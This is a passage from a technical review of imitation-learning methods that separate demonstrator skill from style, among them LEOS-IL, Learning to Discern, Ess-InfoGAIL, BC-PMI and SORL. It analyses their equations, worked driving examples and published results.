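In the wide-range test, the estimated expertise levels were almost exactly right after the first stage. In the low-expertise test, only 43% to 79% of the pairs that the first stage labelled optimal were optimal. A suboptimal pair in this test has a 15.7% chance of coming from the most expert demonstrator and a 17.6% chance of coming from the least expert, so the demonstrators' names give the classifier little to learn from.

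After the second stage, this precision rose to between 88% and 99.9%. Some of the rise depends on information a user would not have, because Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of optimal data, which was 0.5 in one test and 0.1 in the other. On Ant in the low-expertise test, the first stage overestimated this share at about 0.20. Setting k to 0.2 gave a return of 1756.6, compared with 5932.0 at the true share and 5887.6 at half of it. Setting k too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, although it leaves some good demonstrations out of the optimal set.

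### Inverted scores and the expert's answers

Tᵢ does not change if f becomes 1 − f for every pair and α becomes 1 − α for every demonstrator. The algorithm can therefore fit the names perfectly while scoring every optimal pair as suboptimal and ranking the demonstrators in reverse. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may come out inverted, so they ask the expert about five pairs. If most of the answers contradict the labels, they flip all the scores and expertise levels.

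A single query reportedly performs about as well as five, with returns on Ant of 5433.6 in the wide-range test and 5810.2 in the low-expertise test. But a single query is riskier when the first-stage labels are poor. At the roughly 90% accuracy of the five-query run on Ant's low-expertise test, one randomly chosen pair would cause a wrong flip about 10% of the time, compared with about 1% for a majority of five.

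Pan and colleagues compare the unlabelled part of the method to clustering, with the queries used to label the clusters correctly. This assumes that one cluster is good and the other is bad.

### Two good styles

Their experiments can't show what happens when that assumption fails, because both policies came from a single training run and differed greatly in return. The argument below is an inference from their equations, not a result from any of these papers.

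Suppose that six drivers each use two equally good ways of passing a car. Driver i passes on the left a share λᵢ of the time and on the right otherwise, so the driver's data follow

ρᵢ(s, a) = λᵢ ρᴸ(s, a) + (1 − λᵢ) ρᴿ(s, a).

This is LEOS-IL's model with left-hand passing as the optimal policy, right-hand passing as the suboptimal one, and λ as α. The algorithm receives only states, actions and names, so it would run as before and fit the data equally well. If λ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimated expertise levels would too, and they would easily pass the check in step 4. But all six drivers earn the same return, and the estimated expertise would measure only how often each driver passes on the left, or on the right if the labels are swapped.

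The correct description, in which every driver has an expertise of 1, fits worse. It implies that all six drivers behave alike, so the best prediction gives each name a probability of one sixth, with an average loss of ln 6, or 1.792 nats. If each pair reveals the side of the pass and the λ values are evenly spaced, using the side to predict the name lowers the loss to 1.625 nats. Training would therefore move away from the correct description, and more recordings would not help.

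Flipping the labels can't fix this, because it makes right-hand passes optimal and left-hand passes suboptimal, so half of the good driving still counts as bad. An expert who judges the passes fairly would approve all of them, confirming the labels for one style and contradicting the labels for the other. If the two styles are equally common, there is a 50% chance that most of the five answers call for a flip. With 80 drivers who pass on the left and 20 who pass on the right, five random pairs would lead to left-hand passing, the more common style, being labeled "optimal" about 94% of the time.

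If the score measured quality, the expert should agree with nearly all of the labels or almost none. If the expert approved every pair regardless of its label, that would suggest the two groups differ in style. LEOS-IL uses only the majority answer, so it does not use this evidence. A method such as Learning to Discern instead uses a few quality labels to learn what good demonstrations have in common.

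Real drivers would probably differ in both style and skill, but LEOS-IL describes them with only one two-valued label. Training favours whichever division best predicts which driver produced each pair. If drivers always keep to their own side but only sometimes brake late, the side identifies them better than the braking does, and the score would probably represent the side. Lu and colleagues similarly warn that clustering in general can separate the data perfectly and still miss the classes the user wanted.

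## Adding a few labels: Learning to Discern and Ess-InfoGAIL

A method without labels can separate the data by the wrong property. An obvious remedy is to label some recordings to indicate which difference matters. In LEOS-IL, an expert only picks the good group after the method has split the data in two. Learning to Discern (L2D) and Ess-InfoGAIL use labels earlier, while they are still learning the latent space. L2D uses labels for quality, and Ess-InfoGAIL uses labels for behaviour type. Because each method labels only one property, style can still affect L2D's quality score, and quality can still affect Ess-InfoGAIL's codes.

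### How Learning to Discern scores a demonstration

In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) start with a batch of demonstrations labelled good, okay or bad. They use it to pick good demonstrations from a second, unlabelled batch, without a simulator or a reward.

1. Cut each demonstration into segments, which are 48 time steps long in the simulated tests. Add to each state its position in the demonstration, t/T, where T is the total number of steps.
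2. Train an encoder that turns each segment into a short list of numbers, so that similar segments lie close together.
3. Train a second network, the critic Q, to give segments from better demonstrations higher scores.
4. Score segments from the labelled demonstrations and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the scores, with one Gaussian for each quality level.
5. Score the segments of each new demonstration and assign each segment to its most probable level. Rank the demonstrations by their share of "good" segments, and train a policy on the top ones by behaviour cloning.

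The encoder trains on triplets: an anchor segment a, a positive segment p that should lie near it, and a negative segment n that should lie further away. The usual triplet loss is

max( 0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m ),

where d is distance and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least m. In some triplets, the anchor and the positive come from two demonstrations of the same quality and the negative from one of a different quality. But good and bad demonstrations look alike in places. In the nut task, for instance, they all end with the robot placing the nut on the rod. Other triplets therefore pair the final segments of any two demonstrations, whatever their quality, and take the negative from elsewhere in the task.

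The critic trains on pairs, with segment A from a better demonstration than segment B. The usual form of its ranking loss is

ln( 1 + e^−(Q(A) − Q(B)) ).

Equal scores give a loss of 0.693. If A scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.127, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127. The labels only have to rank the demonstrations, so nobody needs to say how much better one is than another.

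### Tests with familiar and unseen operators

The main tests used the nut task on which Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED, with 50 demonstrations from each of six operators, two at each quality level. L2D had labels for 150 of the 300 demonstrations, a lot for a method designed to work with few, and selected 50 of the other 150.

In the first test, each operator contributed equally to the labelled and unlabelled halves, and the policy trained on the 50 chosen demonstrations plus the 50 best labelled ones. In the second, the operators in the unlabelled half were all new, and the policy trained only on the 50 chosen demonstrations.

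| Method | Familiar operators: good ones among the 50 | Success | Unseen operators: good ones among the 50 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 | 44% | 18 | 20% |
| ILEED | | 54% | | |
| Triplet training only | | | 23 | 36% |
| Ranking only | | | 27 | 38% |
| ELICIT | | | 23 | 38% |
| L2D | 43 | 66% | 39 | 44% |
| Perfect choice | 50 | 66% | 50 | 46% |

ELICIT keeps demonstrations whose actions match the predictions of a policy trained on good data. L2D chose more good demonstrations than the other methods, and its policies performed nearly as well as those trained on perfectly chosen demonstrations.

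Kuhar and colleagues then collected new demonstrations from a varied group of operators. For the simulated nut task, 95% of the demonstrations L2D chose were good, against 37% for random choice, and success rose from 10% to 32%. A real robot stacking cubes succeeded in eight of ten trials instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a real lifting task, only 45% of L2D's choices were good, compared with 33% for random choice, although success rose from 30% to 53%.

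All of these comparisons are with random subsets of the same size, so they don't show whether the policy would have done better with all the demonstrations. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested other ways of choosing demonstrations from the same nut data. With the kind of policy that Kuhar and colleagues used, training on all 300 demonstrations gave a success rate of 67.2%, while training on a random 75 gave 28.3%. None of their selections did significantly better than the full data. They did not test L2D, but a user who plans to throw away two thirds of the recordings should first compare the results with training on all of them.

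### How style can enter the quality score

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) groups the operators in this data as "Better", "Adequate" and "Worse", so the quality labels are attached to people. In the unseen-operator test, the labelled half contained one operator at each level, so any habit that distinguished the "Better" operator from the other two predicted the label as well as skill did.

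Suppose the labelled batch has good drivers who all pass on the left and beginners who all pass on the right and brake late. The critic adds u points for passing on the left and v points for braking on time. A good driver then outscores a beginner by u + v, and the ranking loss depends only on that sum. If u + v is 3, the loss is 0.049 however the points are divided. A new driver who passes on the right and brakes on time earns v, while a late braker who passes on the left earns u. With u = 2 and v = 1, L2D would prefer the late braker.

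More labels would help only if they covered different combinations of skill and passing side. If the batch also includes good drivers who pass on the right and late brakers who pass on the left, some pairs have a score difference of v − u. If all four combinations are equally common, the loss is lowest when u is zero.

The test with unseen operators partly checks this. If L2D had learned only the first good operator's habits, it would probably have found about 17 good demonstrations, the number expected by chance, but it found 39. However, the test had only one new operator at each level, and two good operators may well work in a similar way.

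They may, for example, both be fast. The position t/T was meant to give each segment some context, because the same movement can be right at one stage of the task and wrong at another. It also reveals the length of the demonstration. Over 48 steps, t/T rises by 0.30 in a 159-step demonstration but by only 0.12 in a 403-step one. Xu and colleagues found that the 75 shortest demonstrations, 60 of them from the good operators, averaged 159 steps, while a selection made mostly of lower-skill demonstrations averaged 403.

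So choosing by length alone gives 80% good demonstrations. L2D's figure for unseen operators was 78%, though from a different pool and with a larger share selected. Kuhar and colleagues did not include length as a baseline. When they added L2D's components one at a time, the position input most increased the total separation between the scores of the three quality levels, from 0.964 to 1.773. They believe context explains this gain, which is possible, but length may also explain it.

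Whether this counts as leakage depends on the standard. The task rewards only completion, and according to Xu and colleagues all the demonstrations were successful. Without discounting, they have the same return, so under the narrow definition a slow operator differs from a fast one only in style. With discounting, the faster operator has a higher return. In Xu and colleagues' tests, training on the shortest half of the demonstrations also produced a better policy than training on a random half (76.5% against 70.7%), so a preference for speed can be useful even if it is unfair to a careful operator.

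*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that would allow a direct test. A learned score is consistent with a factor if it stays the same whenever that factor does, whatever else changes. To test L2D, one would collect pairs of demonstrations that are equally good but differ in style, and measure how far apart their scores are. Kuhar and colleagues did not run such a test, but they acknowledge that a demonstrator's particular style can blur the line between high and low quality.

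### Ess-InfoGAIL: labels for behaviour type

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides InfoGAIL's latent code into two parts. The first is a categorical variable c for the behaviour type, such as running forwards or backwards. A small set of labelled state-action pairs determines which type each value of c represents. The second is a continuous variable ε, drawn from a uniform distribution, which has no labels and can represent variation within a type.

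Training raises the mutual information between each part and the behaviour. For ε, the term is the same as InfoGAIL's, with a network that predicts ε from the policy's rollouts. For c, there are two lower bounds, which share one network Q:

L₁ = E[ log Q(y | s, a) ] + H(y), averaged over labelled demonstrations with label y,

L₂ = E[ log Q(c | s, a) ] + H(c), averaged over rollouts of the policy under code c.

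L₁ trains Q to classify the labelled demonstrations by type. L₂ then trains the policy so that Q classifies its behaviour under each code as the corresponding type. InfoGAIL has only the second bound, so its codes can come to represent any difference the policy can produce. In Ess-InfoGAIL, the policy's behaviour under code 1 has to resemble the demonstrations labelled 1.

### Correcting for rare types

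InfoGAIL's fixed, equally likely codes caused trouble when 80 drivers passed on the left and 20 on the right. Ess-InfoGAIL learns the probabilities of the codes instead. The difficulty is that a random choice between categories is all or nothing, so training can't compute how a small change in the probabilities would have affected it. Fu and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute, the Gumbel-Softmax distribution:

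cᵢ = exp( (ln pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( (ln pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ ).

Here pᵢ is the probability of type i, gᵢ is random noise, and the temperature τ controls how close the code c is to a definite choice of one type. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and noise values of 0.1 and 0.9, a temperature of 0.1 gives the code (0.997, 0.003), while a temperature of 1 gives (0.64, 0.36). Since c now changes smoothly with p, training can adjust p towards the true shares by comparing rollouts with demonstrations.

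Another term rewards Q for classifying each unlabelled demonstration confidently, and penalises the KL divergence from Q's overall label shares on these demonstrations to the learned probabilities p(c). Unlike Burn-InfoGAIL's corresponding term, it does not favour equal shares when the true ones are unequal. If the true shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and Ess-InfoGAIL has learned them, the penalty is zero for the correct labels and 0.223 nats for an even split.

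### Results with few labels

Fu and colleagues made their demonstrations by training a separate expert policy for each behaviour type and mixing the recordings in unequal amounts. They used a classifier to compare the policy's codes with the true types. The table gives the normalised mutual information between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Task | Types | Share labelled | InfoGAIL, no labels | ACGAIL, all labelled | Ess-InfoGAIL |
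|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 4 | 1% | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.910 |
| Arm reaching for a target | 6 | 0.5% | 0.301 | 0.537 | 0.662 |
| Arm pushing an object | 6 | 1% | 0.604 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Two-legged walker | 3 | 1% | 0.657 | 0.658 | 0.755 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 2% | 0.550 | 0.544 | 0.696 |

Surprisingly, Ess-InfoGAIL beats ACGAIL, which had labels for everything. Fu and colleagues suggest that having unequal amounts of data of each type hurt ACGAIL's classifier, whereas Ess-InfoGAIL's labelled set had the same amount of each. So the comparison is partly between balanced and unbalanced labels. A balanced set also takes more work than you might expect from the small percentages labelled, because someone has to search the recordings for examples of the rare types.

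On the reaching task, the type classifier was right almost 92% of the time with 0.5% of the data labelled, or about ten episodes of each type. The method also tolerated severe imbalance between types. Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.704 when the most common type had 20 times as much data as the least common, and 0.625 when it had 200 times as much. InfoGAIL scored 0.328 and 0.291, respectively. With 12 types instead of 2, Ess-InfoGAIL's score fell from 0.711 to 0.613. Fu and colleagues list as limitations that the user still has to know the number of types in advance and supply labels for each. Simple clustering can do better when the types are easy to separate, as in an experiment described in the section on InfoGAIL.

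### What the free variable can hold

Shu and colleagues pair consistency with a second property, restrictiveness. Applied to Ess-InfoGAIL, c is consistent with behaviour type if fixing c fixes the type, whatever value ε takes. It is restricted to behaviour type if changing c changes nothing except the type. They show that neither property implies the other, and that labels for a factor can guarantee consistency without guaranteeing restrictiveness, even when the model matches the labelled data perfectly.

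If c is consistent with type, ε can't change the type, but it may control anything else that varies, including quality. Suppose the labels mark the side on which a driver passes, and some drivers on each side brake late. The network that predicts ε needs a recognisable difference among drivers who pass on the same side, and braking time would be a suitable one. Low values of ε might then produce late braking and high values early braking. A user who discovered this could choose a safe value, but a program that draws ε at random would brake late part of the time.

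The labelled variable can also encode quality. If the 20 drivers who pass on the right are all beginners, the code for "right" will also produce late braking. In that case c is consistent with the side but not restricted to it, even though the labels are correct.

Fu and colleagues did not test for either kind of leakage. In the circles task, changing ε changed the size of the circle, which looks like a harmless difference in style. They averaged task reward over the behaviour types and did not compare it between values of ε. Their data were also poorly suited to such a test. Every demonstration came from a trained expert policy, so there was little bad behaviour for ε to absorb, and each type had its own reward, so quality could not be compared across types. A suitable test would add poor demonstrations of every type, hold c fixed, and measure return as ε changes.

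### Weak labels for speed and force

A more recent case has two labelled variables, so we can check whether changing one also changes the property assigned to the other. *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics* describes a robot arm that wipes a whiteboard while a person tells it to go faster or press harder. The demonstrator labels each recording 0, 0.5 or 1 for force (weak, moderate, strong) and for speed (slow, moderate, fast). An autoencoder compresses short sequences of movement into three latent variables. Small networks predict the force label from the first variable and the speed label from the second, and the training loss adds their errors to the usual reconstruction error and KL penalty. The third variable has no label. At run time a person sets the first two, and the third stays at zero.

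To measure control, the researchers compared two straight lines. One showed how speed or force changed with the label in reference motions, and the other how it changed with the latent variable in the robot's motions. An error of 0 means the lines coincide, and a variable with no effect has an error of at least 1.

| Model with labels | Force variable: error for force | Force variable: error for speed | Speed variable: error for speed | Speed variable: error for force |
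|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| ACT | 1.47 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

With the LSTM, the speed variable controlled speed well, but it tracked force exactly as closely as the force variable did. With ACT, the force variable controlled speed rather than force. This can happen because the loss requires each variable to predict its own label but has no term that stops it from also encoding the other property.

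The labelled models were easier to control than the unlabelled ones. The unlabelled LSTM's errors were all between 0.92 and 1.11, and the unlabelled ACT failed all 13 wiping trials, while the labelled ACT succeeded in eight of nine. But the KL penalty also changed, from a weight of 4 in the unlabelled models to 0.3 in the labelled LSTM and 1 in the labelled ACT. A heavy penalty can by itself stop a latent code from carrying information, so some of the improvement may have come from the lighter penalty.

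The free third variable was set to zero in every test of the labelled models, so the results don't show what information it held. The demonstrations had no quality labels, so a demonstrator's clumsiness could have ended up in any of the three variables.

In a second task, the arm put a block down on the left, in the centre or on the right. Every model completed the task, but the labels did not give control. The labelled LSTM's errors for speed and position were all above 1. One variable in the plain LSTM, which had no labels, happened to control position almost perfectly, with an error of 0.05, but the researchers did not see this consistently in other models. They suspect that continuous variables with weak labels are poorly suited to distinct choices such as left and right.

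## Weighting actions by how typical they are of a style: BC-PMI

A style label usually applies to a whole recording, even if only part of the recording shows the style. A driver who passes on the left drives much like everyone else before and after the pass. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*. Their method, BC-PMI, trains a style-conditioned policy by behaviour cloning, but gives more weight to recorded actions that are typical of the labelled style.

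### Labels from short programs

BC-PMI needs a style label for every recording. Yang and colleagues prefer supplied labels because styles inferred without supervision are uncontrolled, and researchers can often judge them only qualitatively. Nobody has to label the recordings by hand, though. Zhan, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, use labelling functions, which are short programs that compute a label from a trajectory. One of their examples is

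λ(τ) = 1 if the distance from the first state to the last exceeds c, and 0 otherwise.

The same program can test the policy. The user requests a label, runs the policy and applies the program to the resulting trajectory. The policy's style-consistency is the share of runs that receive the requested label.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on about 520,000 recorded movements of professional basketball players, with labels for speed, displacement, destination, direction and curvature. Their baseline, CTVAE, is a trajectory autoencoder whose encoder and policy also receive the label. Their method, CTVAE-style, also penalizes generated trajectories that don't match the requested label. They can't compute gradients through the labelling function, so they train one network to approximate it and another to predict how each action changes the state.

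With three classes per label, median style-consistency ranged from 61% to 83% for CTVAE and from 81% to 97% for CTVAE-style. However, one of CTVAE-style's five training runs on speed reached only 34%. A third version, which rewarded mutual information between the label and the behaviour much as InfoGAIL does for its code, clearly beat CTVAE only on curvature.

### The weight

BC-PMI minimises the average over the recorded data of

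−w(s, a, z) log π(a | s, z), where w(s, a, z) = p(z | s, a) / p(z).

Here p(z) is the share of the data with label z, and p(z | s, a) is the probability of that label given the state and action. The weight comes from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a pair and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI = ln[ p(s, a, z) / ( p(s, a) p(z) ) ] = ln[ p(z | s, a) / p(z) ].

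The second form follows because p(s, a, z) equals p(z | s, a) p(s, a). The average of PMI over the data is the mutual information between the style and the state-action pair. PMI is negative for a pair more typical of other styles, but its exponential, w, can't be negative. By Bayes' rule, w also equals p(s, a | z) / p(s, a), which is the pair's frequency in this style divided by its frequency in the data overall.

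Suppose left and right passes are equally common, so p(z) is 0.5, and a driver labelled "left" makes these three moves:

| Move | Probability of "left" given the move | PMI (nats) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out to the left | 0.95 | 0.642 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary cruising | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Drifting to the right | 0.1 | −1.609 | 0.2 |

Pulling out to the left counts almost twice as much as cruising, and drifting to the right counts a fifth as much. Without the weights, all three moves would count equally as examples of the left-hand style.

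### The two limits and the cases between them

Yang and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases. If the style is independent of the state and action, every weight is 1, and the policy learns the same behaviour under every label, as in plain behaviour cloning. If every state-action pair belongs to only one style, the weight is 1/p(z), and training amounts to cloning each style separately, with the same total influence for each. For example, if 80 drivers pass on the left and 20 on the right, the weights are 1.25 and 5, so each group's weights add up to 100.

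Conditional cloning takes the label as an input but weights all the data equally. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, it would learn the same policies as BC-PMI at both extremes, so the two methods differ mainly when the styles partly overlap. In a given state, the weighted loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities are proportional to p(a | s, z) × p(z | s, a), whereas conditional cloning reproduces only the first factor.

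For example, suppose that drivers labelled "left" pass on the left 70% of the time and otherwise stay behind the slow car. Drivers labelled "right" are equally common and do the same on the right. For the "left" drivers, BC-PMI gives a left pass a weight of 2 and staying behind a weight of 1. Under that label, the trained policy passes on the left 82% of the time instead of 70%. Exaggerating the style in this way improves the policy's score for matching the label but makes it a less faithful copy of the drivers.

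### Estimating the weight with a network

Computing p(z | s, a) by counting is impractical when the states are game images, so Yang and colleagues use the estimator that Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. A network T(s, a, z) scores combinations of state, action and label.

1. Take a batch of recorded state-action pairs with their own labels.
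2. Make a second batch by giving state-action pairs labels drawn at random from p(z).
3. Update T to increase its average score on the first batch minus the logarithm of the average of e^T on the second.
4. After training, use e^T as the weight.

The quantity in step 3 is a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the state-action pair. It is highest when T equals the PMI plus any constant. The constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

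But the estimates can be noisy. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) attributes the estimator's large variance to the second term in step 3. Yang and colleagues warn of considerable errors when a label is rare. Each class in their Atari data made up 13% to 44% of the recordings, so those tests don't show how well the weight works for a style that only 5% of demonstrators use.

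Yang and colleagues also subtract the average weight from every weight, which is harder to justify. They do this to reduce the variance of the policy updates, as the reinforcement learning algorithm A3C does with a similar baseline. In reinforcement learning, such a subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged because the policy itself chose the actions. Here the demonstrators chose them, so the subtraction changes what the policy learns. The average weight exceeds 1 whenever the data contain any information about style, so cruising, with a weight of 1, would get a negative weight, and training would make the recorded cruising less probable. If two equally common styles were completely separate, every weight would be 2, so subtracting the average would make them all 0 and the policy would learn nothing. The two limits hold only without the subtraction, but the published pseudocode includes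 it.

### Circles, video games and basketball

The first test used an agent that moves in a roughly straight line for 75 steps and then circles in one of four styles. Yang and colleagues measured how far each policy's path strayed from the expert's, using a distance that allows for differences in timing. Compared with conditional cloning, BC-PMI reduced this distance by less than 8% for three styles and by 39% for the fourth, from 18.97 to 11.58. The KL divergence between the policy's and the expert's state-action distributions fell for all four styles, and the two largest drops were from 0.271 to 0.135 and from 0.401 to 0.219.

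The other tests used Zhan and colleagues' basketball data and recordings of people playing three Atari games. The area labels describe which part of the screen a player prefers, and the range labels describe how widely the player moves. The table shows how often the policy's behaviour matched the requested label. The basketball figures are averages over three classes.

| Task and label | Plain cloning | Conditional cloning | CTVAE | InfoGAIL | SORL | BC-PMI |
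|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien, area | 23% | 43% | 52% | 34% | 31% | 61% |
| Alien, range | 31% | 51% | 57% | 31% | 27% | 55% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, area | 17% | 48% | 55% | 33% | 27% | 57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, range | 33% | 53% | 61% | 29% | 30% | 56% |
| Space Invaders, area | 36% | 71% | 66% | 41% | 37% | 83% |
| Space Invaders, firing rate | 27% | 41% | 47% | 36% | 34% | 51% |
| Basketball, destination | 31% | 80% | 79% | 77% | 79% | 92% |
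| Basketball, curvature | 30% | 68% | 60% | 60% | 52% | 81% |

BC-PMI did best on six of the eight tasks, and CTVAE did best on the two range labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that range is harder to recognise from single state-action pairs, which makes the estimated weights less accurate.

The InfoGAIL and SORL columns don't show how those methods perform as designed. Yang and colleagues gave both networks the style label as an extra input and used only the part of SORL that clusters trajectories. They also left out CTVAE-style, the strongest method in Zhan and colleagues' paper, where it reached a median of 97% on destination and 81% on curvature. BC-PMI reached 92% and 81% in Yang and colleagues' paper. CTVAE scored about the same in both papers, so comparing results between them is probably reasonable. BC-PMI is simpler than CTVAE-style because it doesn't need a model of how actions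 change the state, but these results don't show that it is more accurate.

In Space Invaders, some frames show the player outside the area named in the label. These frames made up 16%, 19% and 31% of the data for the left, right and middle areas, and BC-PMI outperformed conditional cloning by 9, 12 and 18 percentage points, respectively. The weight seems to help more when the label is wrong for more frames, which supports the reasoning behind it, although this evidence comes from only three areas in one game.

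Yang and colleagues also tried weighting actions by an ordinary classifier's estimate of p(z | s, a), without dividing by p(z). This worked about as well as BC-PMI for the range labels but worse for the others, with 40% on firing rate compared to 51% for BC-PMI. Dividing by p(z) scales all of a style's weights by the same factor, so with exact estimates and a flexible enough network, both versions would learn the same policy. The gap presumably comes from estimation errors or the balance between styles during training.

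Petitbois and colleagues later tested BC-PMI on seven other datasets and found a smaller benefit. Compared with conditional cloning, BC-PMI raised the share of time steps that matched the requested style by about seven points on two datasets of a simulated runner and by one point or less on three others. On the two humanoid datasets it did worse, scoring 79.2% against 89.1% and 44.6% against 47.1%, though the results varied widely between training runs. Petitbois and colleagues say the scores are similar because the two objectives are similar. They were testing a method that competes with BC-PMI, but the way they label data may also have left fewer errors for the weight to correct. Because a person's style can change partway through a trajectory, they label short windows of it, so fewer steps should have the wrong label.

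### Mistakes that are typical of a style

The weight measures how typical an action is of a style, so mistakes that are typical of a style also get a high weight. Suppose that, approaching a certain corner, drivers labelled "left" brake on time 80% of the time and late 20% of the time, while the equally common "right" drivers always brake on time. Late braking occurs only in the "left" style, so under that label it gets a weight of 2, whereas braking on time gets 0.89. Given the label "left", the BC-PMI policy brakes late 36% of the time, almost twice as often as the "left" drivers. This result is derived from the loss function, not from an experiment.

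If both groups brake late equally often, the weight is 1 and the mistake stays as common as it was. BC-PMI makes a mistake rarer only if it is less typical of the requested style than of the others, as when a "left" driver makes a mistake that is more common among "right" drivers. But it would also make a good move rarer for the same reason.

A label can also affect how well the policy plays. In the Atari game Space Invaders, the policy averaged 94.8 points when given the label for firing rarely, 207.9 with the middle label and 270.6 with the label for firing often. Plain cloning averaged 208.2. Since points measure skill in this game, the firing-rate label partly measures skill too, and a policy that follows the "rarely" label well will play badly. Yang and colleagues don't report scores for conditional cloning, so it isn't clear whether the weighting itself raised or lowered the scores.

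They assume that the demonstrations already perform well enough, and acknowledge that BC-PMI cannot improve on poor ones. They propose combining the weight with reinforcement learning, which would use a reward to distinguish good actions from bad ones within a style.

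## Rewarding performance within a style: SORL and SCIQL

BC-PMI copies a late-braking habit because nothing in its training data marks late braking as bad. Some recordings include a reward for every step, such as points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot covers. A method can use these rewards to measure quality directly and favour the better actions within each style. SORL and SCIQL do this with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded actions and rewards without running it in a simulator. The reward also defines skill, so if it counts only speed, only a style label can keep the method from replacing careful driving with fast driving.

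### The advantage of an action

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the expected return in that state before choosing an action. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

It is positive for an action that is better than usual in that state. Advantage-weighted regression, from a 2019 paper by Peng and colleagues, is behaviour cloning with more weight on such actions. It maximises the average over the recorded data of

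exp( β A(s, a) ) log π(a | s),

where β controls how much the advantage matters. At β = 0, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary cloning.

Suppose drivers approaching a corner brake on time 80% of the time and late 20% of the time, and late braking lowers the return by 2 points. The average loss is 0.4 points, so braking on time has an advantage of 0.4 and braking late has an advantage of −1.6. With β = 1, the weights are 1.49 and 0.20, and the trained policy brakes late 3.3% of the time. BC-PMI raised the rate of late braking from 20% to 36% in the earlier example, where late braking was typical of one style.

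The trained policy's probabilities are proportional to the demonstrators' probabilities multiplied by the weights, so an action no demonstrator took still has zero probability. This is deliberate, because estimates of Q can be far too high for actions missing from the data. But it also means the policy will brake late at a corner if every demonstrator does.

### SORL: cluster first, then improve

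*Stylized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents SORL, which groups trajectories into styles without labels and then trains an improved policy for each group. SORL forms the groups using expectation-maximisation, alternating between assigning trajectories to policies and updating the policies.

1. Choose the number of styles and start with one policy for each.
2. For each trajectory, estimate the probability that each policy produced it.
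3. Update each policy by behaviour cloning, with each trajectory weighted by its probability of belonging to that policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Train a final policy for each style by advantage-weighted regression, again weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging to the style.

An exact calculation in step 2 would multiply the probabilities that a policy gives to each action in a trajectory. Mao and colleagues average them instead, because the product was numerically unstable. The two methods can weight policies very differently on long trajectories. If one policy gives each of 100 actions a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5, the first policy's product is more than 80 million times larger. Its average is only 1.2 times larger, so both policies train on the trajectory with nearly equal weight.

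Step 5 comes from a constrained problem: maximise return while keeping the KL divergence from the new policy to the cluster's policy below a limit. The solution is

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ μᵢ(a | s) exp( β A(s, a) ),

where μᵢ is the policy that imitates cluster i. A larger β corresponds to a looser limit. Mao and colleagues compute the advantage for the whole dataset, not for each cluster, since they find that this estimate is often of higher quality. The drawback is that an action may pay off only if the player continues in the same style, and its advantage under everyone's average play can then be too low.

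The number of styles is finite and the user has to choose it. *Discovering Multiple Solutions from a Single Task* (2024) contrasts this with its own method, which also allows a continuous style variable.

### What SORL's clusters separate

The clustering step does not use the reward, so it could put good and bad trajectories in different clusters. If 20 of 100 drivers always brake late and the drivers differ in little else, using two clusters would probably give the late brakers their own policy. Advantage weighting couldn't correct that policy, because its cluster contains no examples of braking on time. If those drivers braked on time in 30% of cases, the weights from the earlier example would raise the policy's rate to 76%.

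Mao and colleagues' clearest test is a small shooting game on a grid. A player earns 10 points for shooting the opponent, which ends the game, and 1 point for each star collected. The recordings mix two winning strategies, shooting and collecting stars. With two clusters, each of SORL's policies mainly followed one of these strategies, and they won 51.0% and 59.3% of their games. With three to five clusters, policies that collected almost no stars won 36% to 40%, while the others won 50% to 65%.

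The clusters reflected ways of playing, but they also predicted success. The shooting demonstrations may still have been good, since they came from a winning strategy and the policy may have imitated them badly. Shooting is still a style under the broad definition, but under the narrow one, much of the difference between the learned policies is in quality.

The other datasets are less informative about this. The Atari recordings came from three people playing under controlled conditions that kept the quality high, so there were few bad games to group into a cluster. On Ms. Pac-Man, the three policies tended to go to different corners first, but one person had played 16 of the 20 recorded games, so the clusters may partly reflect variation within that person's play.

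Data from online players of the basketball game *Dunk City Dynasty* varied much more in quality. The three policies clearly differed in where they scored, with 83.3%, 66.7% and 33.3% of their goals coming from inside the restricted area near the basket. Mao and colleagues report only the return averaged across the three policies, though, so we can't tell whether one cluster contained most of the weaker players.

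Adding the second stage raised this average return from 0.7 to 5.3. It also raised the average score in five of six Atari games, although several of the gains were small compared with the variation between training runs. The average score of SORL's three policies was higher than that of a single policy trained by advantage-weighted regression in five of the six games, so offering several styles sacrificed little performance there.

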